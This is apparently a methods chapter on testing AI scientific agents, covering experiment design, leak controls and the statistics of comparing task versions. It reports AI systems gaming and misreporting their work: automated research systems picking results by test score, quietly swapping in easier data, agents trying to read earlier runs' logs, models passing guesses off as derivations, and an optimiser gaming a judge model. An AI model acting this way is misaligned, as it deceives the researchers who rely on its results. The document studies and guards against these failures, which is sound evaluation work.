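Swapping role names is worth testing in both directions. A theorist agent may accept a weak argument from a "director" and dismiss a good one from an "assistant", and these errors could cancel out in the average score. The swapped messages also have to come from the same stage of the work, or the theorist may react to a mention of a test that hasn't happened yet.

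*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) comes close to this design, but uses two calls to one model instead of two agents. In the test, models proposed claims about how changes to a neural network affect its accuracy. Software could check every claim because complete tables of results exist for two families of networks. In one arm, GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small experiments, read the results and then proposed ten claims. Two control arms used the same experiments, but the model received shuffled results in one and no results in the other.

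To avoid rewarding the obvious, Yang and Shi compared truth with expectation. A panel of other models rated every possible claim without seeing the results, and a statistical model converted the ratings into calibrated probabilities. The score for a run is

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability the panel's ratings imply. A true claim that the panel put at 0.3 adds 0.7, and a false one at 0.3 subtracts 0.3.

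| GPT-6 Astra's advantage in R with real results | Image-recognition networks | Small general-purpose networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over shuffled results | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| Over no results | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The model therefore used the content of the results. Shuffled results were also worse than none, by about half a claim per run. A swapped message can lower the score more than a blank one, so a fall in score after a swap combines the loss of good information with the effect of bad information. Separating the two effects requires testing the blank version too.

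Using the results sometimes made the claims less accurate. On the image-recognition networks, 50% of the claims made with real results were true, compared with about 69% of those made without any. R still rose because the true claims were less expected. On the other family, a single call that drafted 40 claims scored as well as the two-stage procedure and used about two-thirds as many tokens.

### Whether a model's choice of hypotheses tracks the truth

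Many multi-agent systems have one agent generate hypotheses and another select among them. Yang and Shi tested such a step in a preregistered experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5. One call drafted 30 claims about the image-recognition networks, and a second call to the same model selected 10 of them. The panel had no part in the selection and served only as the standard for comparison.

Selection raised R by 1.77 per run compared with asking for ten claims directly. The share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%, or about 0.4 more true claims in a list of ten. The remaining gain of about 1.4 came from keeping claims that the panel thought less likely. The result is good evidence that the model could find less expected truths without losing accuracy, but weak evidence that selection makes hypotheses much more likely to be true.

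Both the larger pool and the selection call mattered. Claims chosen at random from the same pools had an average R of 1.32, compared with 2.87 for those the model chose. But the 240 claims the model kept included only 93 distinct ones, and a few that recurred across runs account for much of the gain.

The selection step worked, but probably not in the way its role description specified. The model was supposed to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to doubt. Yang and Shi had separately asked Sonnet how likely each claim was, without showing it the pools. By those ratings, only 27% of the claims it kept reached 55%, compared with 45% of those it rejected. Only five of the 24 selection replies mentioned other models.

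The panel members' own ratings matched the truth to some extent. On the image-recognition networks, Claude Haiku 5.5 rated a true claim above a false one 67% of the time, compared with 88% for Opus 5.5 and 91% for GPT-6 Astra. The tables are public, so the models may have remembered some of the answers.

A model's approval was a much worse guide to whether claims were true once the system had adapted to it. In a separate arm, an optimiser rewrote the instructions to raise the novelty and quality ratings from a judge model. The new instructions forbade two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, but these were the kinds most often true. On the small general-purpose networks, the judge's rating of Opus's claims then rose from 8.2 to 10.0 on a scale of 2 to 20, while the share that were true fell from 90% to 42%. The optimiser produced only one set of instructions, but accuracy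 fell by 46% to 68% for all three generators. A critic that approves hypotheses can have the same effect if nobody checks them against data.

### Agreement, conformity and recognised experiments

Agents may agree because they persuaded each other, or because they share a model, a prompt and a set of readings. Shuffling runs gives a baseline for agreement. Suppose the theorist and critic name the same ion in 80% of runs, and still agree 75% of the time when the experimenter pairs each theorist's answer with a critic's answer from a different run on the same vial. Most of the agreement then needs no communication. The remaining five percentage points could come from the readings that both agents saw in a run, so a further test should show both agents the log but block their messages.

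Researchers who simulate human groups with language models face the same problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six requirements for such simulations, two of which apply directly to scientific agents. *Minimal control* means the prompt contains only the situation and the available actions, with no instructions on how to behave. If a critic's prompt includes "be sceptical of first answers", its scepticism is evidence of following instructions. *Unawareness* means agents can't tell what the experiment is meant to show. If an agent recognises a famous conformity experiment, it may act out the published result.

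The audit behind the principles covered 576 simulations. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the instructions from these simulations and correctly identified the experiment's purpose in 65.2% of cases. They judged that 50.6% of the prompts contained unnecessary steering, though they agreed only moderately with human judges on this. The 65.2% figure may overstate the problem, because a model that can identify an experiment when asked may not think about it while taking part.

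One repeated experiment tested the effect of minimal control in a simulation of how fake news spreads. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and on average 56% of them ended up believing the story. Without that instruction, 33% did. The researchers then reworded both prompts by a comparable amount, as a placebo edit. The gap narrowed from 23 percentage points to 16 but remained, so the instruction had an effect beyond that of rewording.

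For conformity, they repeated an experiment in which an agent answered a multiple-choice question and then learned how many peers had chosen each option. In the new version, the agent heard the peers' opinions in a group discussion instead. The odds that the agent changed its answer were 1.54 times as high with the original tally as in the discussion. For example, if 30% of agents changed their answers in the discussion, about 40% would do so with the tally.

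*The PIMMUR Principles* attributes much of the reported herd behaviour to agents recognising the experiment. But the discussion also gave the agents arguments, longer prompts and a less exact count of opinions. Any of these could have reduced conformity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. A better test for a scientific agent would keep the tally and vary whether the peers are right, and include a version that only asks the agent to answer again. An agent that moves towards correct and incorrect majorities equally often is following the count.

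Another of the repeated experiments separates the causes better. Groups of three agents decided who were friends and who were enemies. An old theory in social psychology predicts that such groups will settle into certain balanced patterns, and they did so 61% of the time in the original design and 34% after a full redesign. When the researchers tried the changes separately, letting the agents interact made almost no difference, giving them varied backgrounds lowered the figure by 14 percentage points, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26. When the purpose was obvious, agents often named the theory in their reasoning before they chose their friends.

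## Closing off leaked answers, visible scores and human hints

The comparisons described so far assume that an agent has to solve the task to get the answer. A leak is any way for the agent to get the answer or the score without solving the task. In the ion task, the agent might remember the exercise from a textbook, find an earlier run's report in a shared folder, or keep submitting lists of ions until the score on the screen is perfect. Nobody planted these leaks, so there is no version of the task without them to use for comparison. The experimenter has to look for them before the runs start.

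| Leak | How it could affect the ion task | Control | What the control can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data contain the task | The agent remembers a published solution | Generate new tasks and keep them private | A new task that closely resembles an old one |
| The test score is visible during the work | The agent resubmits until the score is perfect | Score the final answer once, and show the score to nobody before then | An agent that tunes its work to a practice score instead |
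| The answer format permits guessing | Three candidate ions give seven possible lists, so one blind guess in seven is right | Require a derivation that rules out the other answers | A derivation written to fit a guess |
| Runs share files | The agent opens the previous run's report | Give each run a separate environment | Clues in file names, or notes the model carries between sessions |
| People steer the agent | A chemist asks whether it has tried hot water | Publish the full transcript of every run | Whatever the model learned in training |

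A cue-only baseline can reveal leaked answers and human hints, because it shows how often a solver succeeds without the evidence. Giving each run its own environment is the easiest control to set up, and Albert's designers adopted it after agents tried to read old logs. An experimenter can test the separation by leaving a decoy report with a wrong list of ions on the same machine but outside the run's environment. If the agent submits that list, it has read files outside its environment.

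### Four failures in automated machine learning research

Visible scores are a particular problem in machine learning research, where papers usually have to report high scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a research question into a finished paper, for four ways of inflating scores. Both systems ran on models that are now old.

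To rule out remembered answers, Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the row by combining conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

The first possible failure was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. It might pick one because it is well known or listed first rather than because it is easy, so Luo and colleagues gave the datasets random five-letter names and changed their order each time. The only useful information was the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which they made up and set higher for easier datasets. A second version of the prompt left these accuracies out.

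Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 779 of the 945 runs in which it chose any. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs. It did the same in 738 of 927 runs without the accuracies, so it was following position, not difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the accuracies, and the easiest fifth of the datasets made up 47% of its choices when it saw the accuracies and 18% when it didn't.

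Luo and colleagues describe this as a bias towards easy datasets. The comparison shows that the listed accuracy influenced the choice, but it is less clear why. A system trying to beat the previous best result would have reason to avoid datasets where that result was already high.

The second failure was using test data in training. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that limit would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Each system ran 20 times. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times and scored 100% in three of those runs.

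The generated code showed that the two systems had used only part of the dataset or made up an easier one, and that neither had looked at the test labels. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the change in data. The score limit had revealed a problem, but only the code could show that it wasn't the one the limit was meant to detect. The limit also can't catch a weak system that uses only some of the test labels. Several of Agent Laboratory's programs scored about 50%, so they could have used many test labels and still stayed well below the limit.

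For the third failure, reporting only a flattering metric, the experiment needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but could disagree. Luo and colleagues invented a shape-weighted accuracy,

SWA = Σ cᵢ · [item i correct] / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i and the bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A matching metric counts colours. If a program gets a row with one shape right and a row with four shapes wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 1/2 but its SWA is 1/5. Flipping labels only on rows with many colours lowers the colour metric more than the shape metric, and the reverse. A system that reports whatever looks best should switch metrics when the flipped rows change.

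The agents' choices of metric were arbitrary, but they aren't evidence of an attempt to flatter the results. In all 20 runs where the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it replaced them with others, such as training loss.

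### Choosing a result by its test score

The fourth failure was running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. Both systems contain a component that compares finished experiments and picks one to build on or report. Luo and colleagues gave this component five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate had the worst test score. Each system made 200 choices in each condition.

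| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

This is the clearest result of the four because the two versions differ only in the test scores. A careful reviewer might reasonably investigate a candidate whose test score is far below its validation score, but that gap wouldn't justify choosing the candidate with the worst validation score, as The AI Scientist v2 did half the time. The remedy is to design the scaffold so that the component that selects results never receives the test scores.

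This kind of selection inflates results more when the test set is small. Suppose five candidates are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently by chance. The highest measured accuracy will on average be 1.16 standard errors above the true value. If the true accuracy is 80%, that is about half a percentage point with 10,000 test items and almost five points with 100.

### What auditors can see in the logs

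Luo and colleagues then tested how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these failures. Newer models have since replaced it. For each failure, the auditor judged 200 research projects, half of which had the problem, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

| Failure | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
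| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the paper, which may be partly due to how the researchers built the test. Some failures were rare or absent in real projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand, and they describe changing the code and logs to do so. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained nothing for the auditor to find. The basic point still holds, because readers can't tell from a paper alone that it left out a failed experiment. But the size of the improvement may differ for naturally occurring failures.

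Even with the logs, the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. Such an auditor is useful for deciding which projects a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers. Luo and colleagues added the logs and the code at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which helped more.

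### Right answers without a derivation

Hiding the score doesn't prevent an agent from guessing an answer and checking that it seems to fit. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking when the answer is correct but a shortcut has replaced the step that the problem is meant to test. They ask three questions about a solution:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step?
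- Does it avoid the ability the problem targets, instead of using that ability in an unexpected way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that one candidate fits some of the conditions?

In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, calculated that this was 81% thallium, and stopped. The answer was right, but the model had not ruled out the carbonate (87% thallium) or the nitrate (77%).

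Another of Ren and colleagues' examples of a hack is less convincing. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to find roughly where the primes lay, near 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. The match proves that the answer is right, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a search instead of number theory.

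Guessing and then running a decisive test is good practice for a scientific agent, as it is for the physics expert who guessed conservation of energy. So the third question matters most when judging an agent, and the second matters mainly when testing a particular technique.

To apply the definition to thousands of solutions, Ren and colleagues asked 21 specialists with PhDs to label 300 solutions in maths, physics and chemistry. They used these labels to develop a judge that combines the votes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, all since replaced. No model judged its own solutions, and the judges did not see the correct answers. The combined verdict agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time.

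It flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions. These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones, although the definition requires a correct answer. Among correct answers to the competition and exam problems, the flagged share was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (8.2%) and highest for GPT-4.1 (44.1%), with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. The results for the harder problems also include weak older models that did not attempt the textbook ones. For the strongest version in each model family, the three rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, a smaller rise with difficulty.

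Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed 39% of the hacks the specialists found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But those error rates don't make the estimate a lower bound for every model. The judge would flag 21% of solutions from a model that hacked 10% of the time, and would understate the rate only when the true figure was above about 30%. The error rates probably vary with the problems, since the judge flagged so few textbook solutions. A separate correction, based on an earlier version of the judge, did raise the estimates for the three strongest models in every subject. The overall pattern seems sound, but the exact rates could be too high or too low.

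Checking each step for mistakes is not a substitute for removing leaked answers and other cues. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with correct answers, it flagged 53% of the honest ones for small slips, while a solution that finds the answer by numerical search can pass if it contains no errors. A step checker is better suited to catching a cruder failure described in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), where a model's wrong equation gives x = −827 and its next line states the correct answer, 73.

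### Asking for a derivation

Ren and colleagues also tried to prevent shortcuts by writing four versions of the prompt, all of which allowed the model to answer that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. Without that option, a model might present a guess as a derivation. The table shows results for three models on competition and exam problems, as percentages of 1,008 solutions.

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and not flagged | Flagged, right or wrong | Declined to answer |
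| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0 |
| Forbids each kind of shortcut | 38.3 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Requires an argument that no other answer is possible | 37.6 | 34.1 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| States the grading rule and allows legitimate enumeration | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Asks for a plan first, with key steps marked as derived or guessed | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

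With the first three new prompts, the share of correct answers fell, but the share that were both correct and unflagged barely changed. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts. The strictest prompt also discouraged honest work. In physics, where shortcuts had rarely led to correct answers, it cut the correct and unflagged share from 26.7% to 20.9%. Stating the grading rule looks like the best compromise, because it nearly halved the flagged share and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

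However, Ren and colleagues wrote the prompts and the judge's instructions from the same labels. A model could learn from the prompt how to write solutions the judge would accept, so some of the fall in flagged solutions may reflect a change in presentation. One solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An early version of the judge accepted the claim, but a specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

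Claims like that are easier to check when a scientific agent makes them, because its tool calls are logged. In the ion task, the experimenter could require the agent to name the test that confirmed or excluded each ion. A script could then look for each test in the log and compare the reported result with the real one. This would expose an invented test, but it wouldn't detect an agent that guessed silver first and ran the right tests afterwards. That agent has done nothing improper, as long as the tests could have proved its guess wrong.

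### Publishing the whole transcript

In real discoveries, the people working with the agent can also supply answers. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders can't evaluate a discovery credited to an AI without the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and responses. The log shows how much of the discovery came from the scientists' prompts.

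A single conversation may not be enough, because many systems carry summaries from one chat to the next, so Mossel asks for the context of every chat that contributed. He also wants to know about failed attempts, since a group that reports only its successes makes the model look more useful than it was. A researcher who starts 20 runs and publishes one has influenced the result, even without giving the model any hints.

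Suppose an agent in the ion task reports lead, and a chemist replies, "Did you try heating the solid?" The agent heats it, sees that nothing dissolves and changes its answer to silver. The agent used the evidence correctly, but the chemist chose the decisive experiment. The transcript shows this, but a summary such as "the agent identified silver with minimal supervision" would leave it out. An experimenter could also replay the run from that point with a neutral reply ("please continue") and count how often the agent thinks of heating the solid without the hint.

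Mossel considers the transcript the easiest of the four to provide and the training data probably the most important. No major commercial developer publishes its training data, though IBM does for its Granite models. He concludes that, without this information, claims that language models reason can't be refuted. This conclusion is too strong for tests in general, because an experimenter can generate new systems at random, as Ji and colleagues did for Unsatz, and then doesn't need the training data. His argument is much stronger for a one-off discovery, because nobody can rerun it on an equivalent problem that is still unsolved.

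### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute that began in September 2026 shows why these records matter. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

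Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 study of a virus called MarsHill had already identified the system's enzyme and proposed an associated RNA, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's experiments confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, but haven't shown that the enzyme is active.

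In Anthropic's account, as reported in Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, people asked for unusual examples of reverse transcriptases and later did the laboratory work. In between, 949 agent sessions worked for 21.5 hours without human intervention. They collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to about 20. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the DNA near a known enzyme.

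Four days after the announcement, The New York Times published a challenge to this account. The Irish Times' syndicated version, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reports a University of Copenhagen specialist's objection that his group had shared its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, which draws on the same story, adds that the biologist, named Mestre, said his team had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. The team had not published its findings. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his team's work. He raised the second as a possibility and did not claim he could prove it.

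Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. On its announcement page, last modified on 7 October, Anthropic still describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The two accounts don't contradict each other on the basic facts. Mestre's group could have found the system first, and Claude could have found it again without their help. The repeats were in a public genome. That same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. Independent discovery is therefore quite plausible, but that doesn't show it happened here.

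A full transcript would show whether anyone at Anthropic mentioned repeats or pointed the agents towards these viruses, and whether the reported search followed earlier failed ones. The session log evidently survives, since Infobae quotes a line in which the agent says it can see the repeats by eye. Anthropic has published this kind of information before. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* links to the initial prompt that Claude received for another biology project. But a transcript can't show what the model had learned in training, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of that.

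In one experiment, Anthropic had seven of its models describe the system from the same DNA sequences. When the prompt contained the DNA, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of those attempts it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. A model that already knew about the repeats would have had less need to read the DNA, so the drop is some indirect evidence that detection depended on the sequence. It isn't conclusive, because a model with a faint memory of the repeats might recall them only when it sees the right DNA.

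The methods used on other agents could test this more directly. Researchers could ask the model what lies beside the MarsHill enzyme without showing it any DNA. They could also give it the genome with the repeats scrambled, and a different genome with new repeats inserted. A model that works from the sequence should find the inserted repeats and report none in the scrambled genome. Even then, knowledge from training could have influenced which of the 3,500 candidates the agents chose to examine, so researchers would also have to rerun that selection with the viruses' names removed.

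## Analysing the results and ruling out other explanations

Running an agent 100 times on one vial reveals much less about how it handles ion tasks in general than running it once on each of 100 vials. An agent that solves a vial once will often solve it again for reasons specific to that vial. An experimenter should therefore treat the task, not the run, as the unit of analysis.

### Counting tasks instead of runs

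*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It failed 83 of the tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so its results varied on only 35. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second, or about 20%. The precision of that score depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

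| What could have turned out differently | Standard error of the score |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's behaviour, on the same 128 tasks | 1.0 points |
| All 512 runs, wrongly treated as independent | 1.75 points |
| The agent's behaviour and the choice of tasks | About 3.0 points |

The paper gives the first two figures, and the third follows from them. The outcome of a single run has a variance of 0.195 × 0.805 = 0.157. About 34% of that comes from the agent behaving differently on the same task, and the other 66% from some tasks being harder than others. Four runs per task reduce only the first part:

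√(0.157 × (0.66 + 0.34/4) / 128) ≈ 0.030

In general, with n tasks and K runs of each,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, but running each task more times reduces only the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with a single run, two runs of each task remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but further runs can never bring the reduction above two thirds.

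Repeated runs are still needed when the model's temperature is set to zero, which makes it pick its most likely next word each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores from single runs had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points at temperature zero. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs, because this changes the behaviour the experimenter set out to measure.

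Tasks can be related to each other too. If the 100 ion tasks are ten vials at ten concentrations each, the agent may fail all ten versions of a vial for one reason. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests whether language models share human illusions about time, has 6,684 pairs of scenarios but only 115 templates, so it groups the pairs by template when calculating its errors. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he grouped the questions by passage.

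### The ion task in numbers

Suppose an experimenter writes 100 unrelated ion tasks and runs the agent on two versions of each, the original and a misleading one, once per version. In the misleading version, the sample code always suggests an ion that isn't in the vial. All the counts here are invented.

| | Solved with misleading code | Failed with misleading code | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
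| Solved in the original | 50 | 22 | 72 |
| Failed in the original | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The agent solves 72% of the original tasks and 54% of the misleading ones, a drop of 18 points. The drop depends only on the 26 tasks where the two results differ. If b is the number solved only in the original and c the number solved only with the misleading code, then

difference = (b − c) / n = (22 − 4) / 100 = 0.18

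standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(26 − 3.24) / 100 ≈ 0.048

95% interval = 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.048, or about 9 to 27 points

McNemar's test uses the same 26 tasks to ask whether chance could explain the drop. If the code had no effect, a task whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the experimenter would expect about 13 of each. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 26 ≈ 12.5

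If there were no effect, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of experiments, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur in about 0.05%.

Comparing 72% with 54% as if they came from two unrelated sets of tasks would give a wider interval, from 5 to 31 points. Pairing helps because a hard vial is hard in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Much of the remaining uncertainty often comes from the agent's inconsistency between runs, and averaging repeated runs can reduce that uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each solve about half of 164 coding problems. Without pairing, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged repeat runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic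 applies to comparing two versions of a task.

With repeated runs, each task has a success rate in each version instead of a single pass or fail, so McNemar's test no longer fits. The experimenter can resample by task instead:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of each task together in both versions.
2. Calculate the average difference between the versions.
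3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the tasks come in families, the experimenter draws whole families. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of paired and grouped analysis.

Another useful check is to compare the original version with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If two sets of runs on the original ion tasks differ significantly in more than about 5% of comparisons, something is wrong with the analysis.

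### After subtracting the placebo effect

Suppose the agent solves 71 of the tasks with a placebo, a meaningless code such as QX-07. The presence of a code then accounts for one point of the 18-point drop, and what the misleading code suggests accounts for the other 17. The one-point estimate is itself uncertain, so the experimenter should compare the placebo and misleading versions directly, task by task. If the agent solves 21 tasks only with the placebo and 4 only with the misleading code, the drop is 17 points, with an interval from 8 to 26.

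The 17-point difference could still have arisen in several ways. The agent may have trusted the code, used up its sample on extra tests, or noticed the conflict and declined to answer, which a pass-or-fail score counts as a failure. Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking the agent's answers and tool calls. The agent was probably misled if most of the failures named the ion that the code suggested, but probably not if most contained no answer.

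The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed across tasks. The code might reverse the result on 17 tasks every time, or it might make the agent slightly less reliable on all of them. Distinguishing these cases requires running each version more than once, and ten runs are enough.

The result may not extend beyond this style of code. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the wordings in a test, like the tasks, as a sample from all those the experimenter might have used, and it counts the harness as part of the wording. By that reasoning, a test with one phrasing in one harness samples only one wording, however many vials it uses. Assigning several phrasings to tasks at random would support a broader claim about misleading codes.

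### Rival explanations

The score can drop or stay steady for reasons other than whether the agent relied on the cue. Most of the controls in this table have to be in place before the experiment starts.

| Result | Rival explanation | Control | Sign that the rival explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | The changed task is harder | Run a reference solver that can't see the cue on both versions | The solver also fails more often or needs more steps |
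| Drop | The wording is unfamiliar | Use a placebo edit that is equally unusual | The placebo causes a similar drop |
| Drop | The input is longer | Add neutral text of the same length | The neutral text causes a similar drop |
| Drop | The edit removed useful knowledge | Restore the knowledge in neutral terms | The score recovers |
| Drop | The agent's results vary at random | Run the original version twice | The two sets of runs differ by as much |
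| No drop | The tasks are too easy (a ceiling) | Use harder tasks or a smaller budget | A drop appears |
| No drop | The cue is too weak | Add a cue that is known to work | The known cue causes a drop |
| No drop | There are too few tasks | Calculate the interval | The interval includes effects large enough to matter |

The first explanation applies to harder altered worlds, such as those with exponents of 2.6. It also applies to a much-cited test of school maths. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 word problems from a public benchmark and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested, which are now old, did worse on the new versions, and the paper concluded that their logical reasoning was limited.

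Its significance test compared the average score on the 50 new problem sets with the score on the original set, treating the original score as exact. Suppose the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and average 1 point below the original. The test then gives t = 1 / (3/√50) ≈ 2.4, which is significant. But the original is also a single set of 100 problems, and the score on a single set typically differs from the average by about 3 points by chance, so chance could easily explain the 1-point gap.

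Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed 20 of the models by resampling whole problem templates. They found a significant change for only eight, before any correction for testing 20 models. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and that this difference explained half of the remaining significant cases.

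When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, the effect lost significance for five of the eight models under all four new formats. Some of the effect would probably have faded in any second test, though, because they retested only the models that had shown a significant change the first time. The twelve models without a significant change may also have been affected, but too slightly to detect with 100 templates. The reanalysis is good evidence against the claim that all these models depend on familiar wording, but it doesn't show that most of them are free of that dependence. It also left out the four OpenAI models and the harder versions with irrelevant clauses added.

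In a later version, *GSM-Symbolic* acknowledges a criticism of its significance test but states that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main point. That reply would be fair if every model's score had dropped by 30 points. A drop of a few points could be due to chance, so statistical tests are needed to judge whether there is an effect to explain.

### When the score doesn't drop

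A finding of "no significant drop" often reflects how small the experiment was. Suppose an experimenter runs 20 ion tasks with and without misleading code. The agent fails four tasks only when the misleading code is present and one only when it is absent. Its success rate drops by 15 percentage points, but the confidence interval for the drop runs from −6 to 36, so the result is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

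To claim that a cue has no important effect, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how small an effect would be unimportant, then show that the interval excludes anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such limits in advance. If the limit is five points and the observed difference is exactly zero, a 95% interval fits inside it when

n ≥ (share of tasks that change) × (1.96 / 0.05)²

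If 10% of tasks change result between versions, that takes about 150 tasks. If 26% do, as in the ion example, it takes about 400. Repeated runs can lower the number of tasks needed by averaging out some of the changes.

Ceiling effects are easier to spot. An agent that solves 99 of 100 vials in every version may have enough spare budget to recover from a bad hint, and a smaller sample would reveal whether it had been misled along the way. Weak agents have few correct answers to lose, so it helps to report losses as a share of what the agent could solve. In the ion example, the agent given the misleading code failed 22 of the 72 tasks it had otherwise solved, or 31%, though it would have failed some of those on a plain rerun as well.

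### Choosing the cue after seeing the results

Luck inflates the largest of several cue effects, just as it inflates the best of several test scores. If an experimenter tries ten misleading codes that have no effect, and each estimate has an independent standard error of five points, the largest estimate will on average be nearly eight points. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that this problem is worse with language models than with human subjects, because trying another prompt costs almost nothing, while human subjects' time limits how much a researcher can try.

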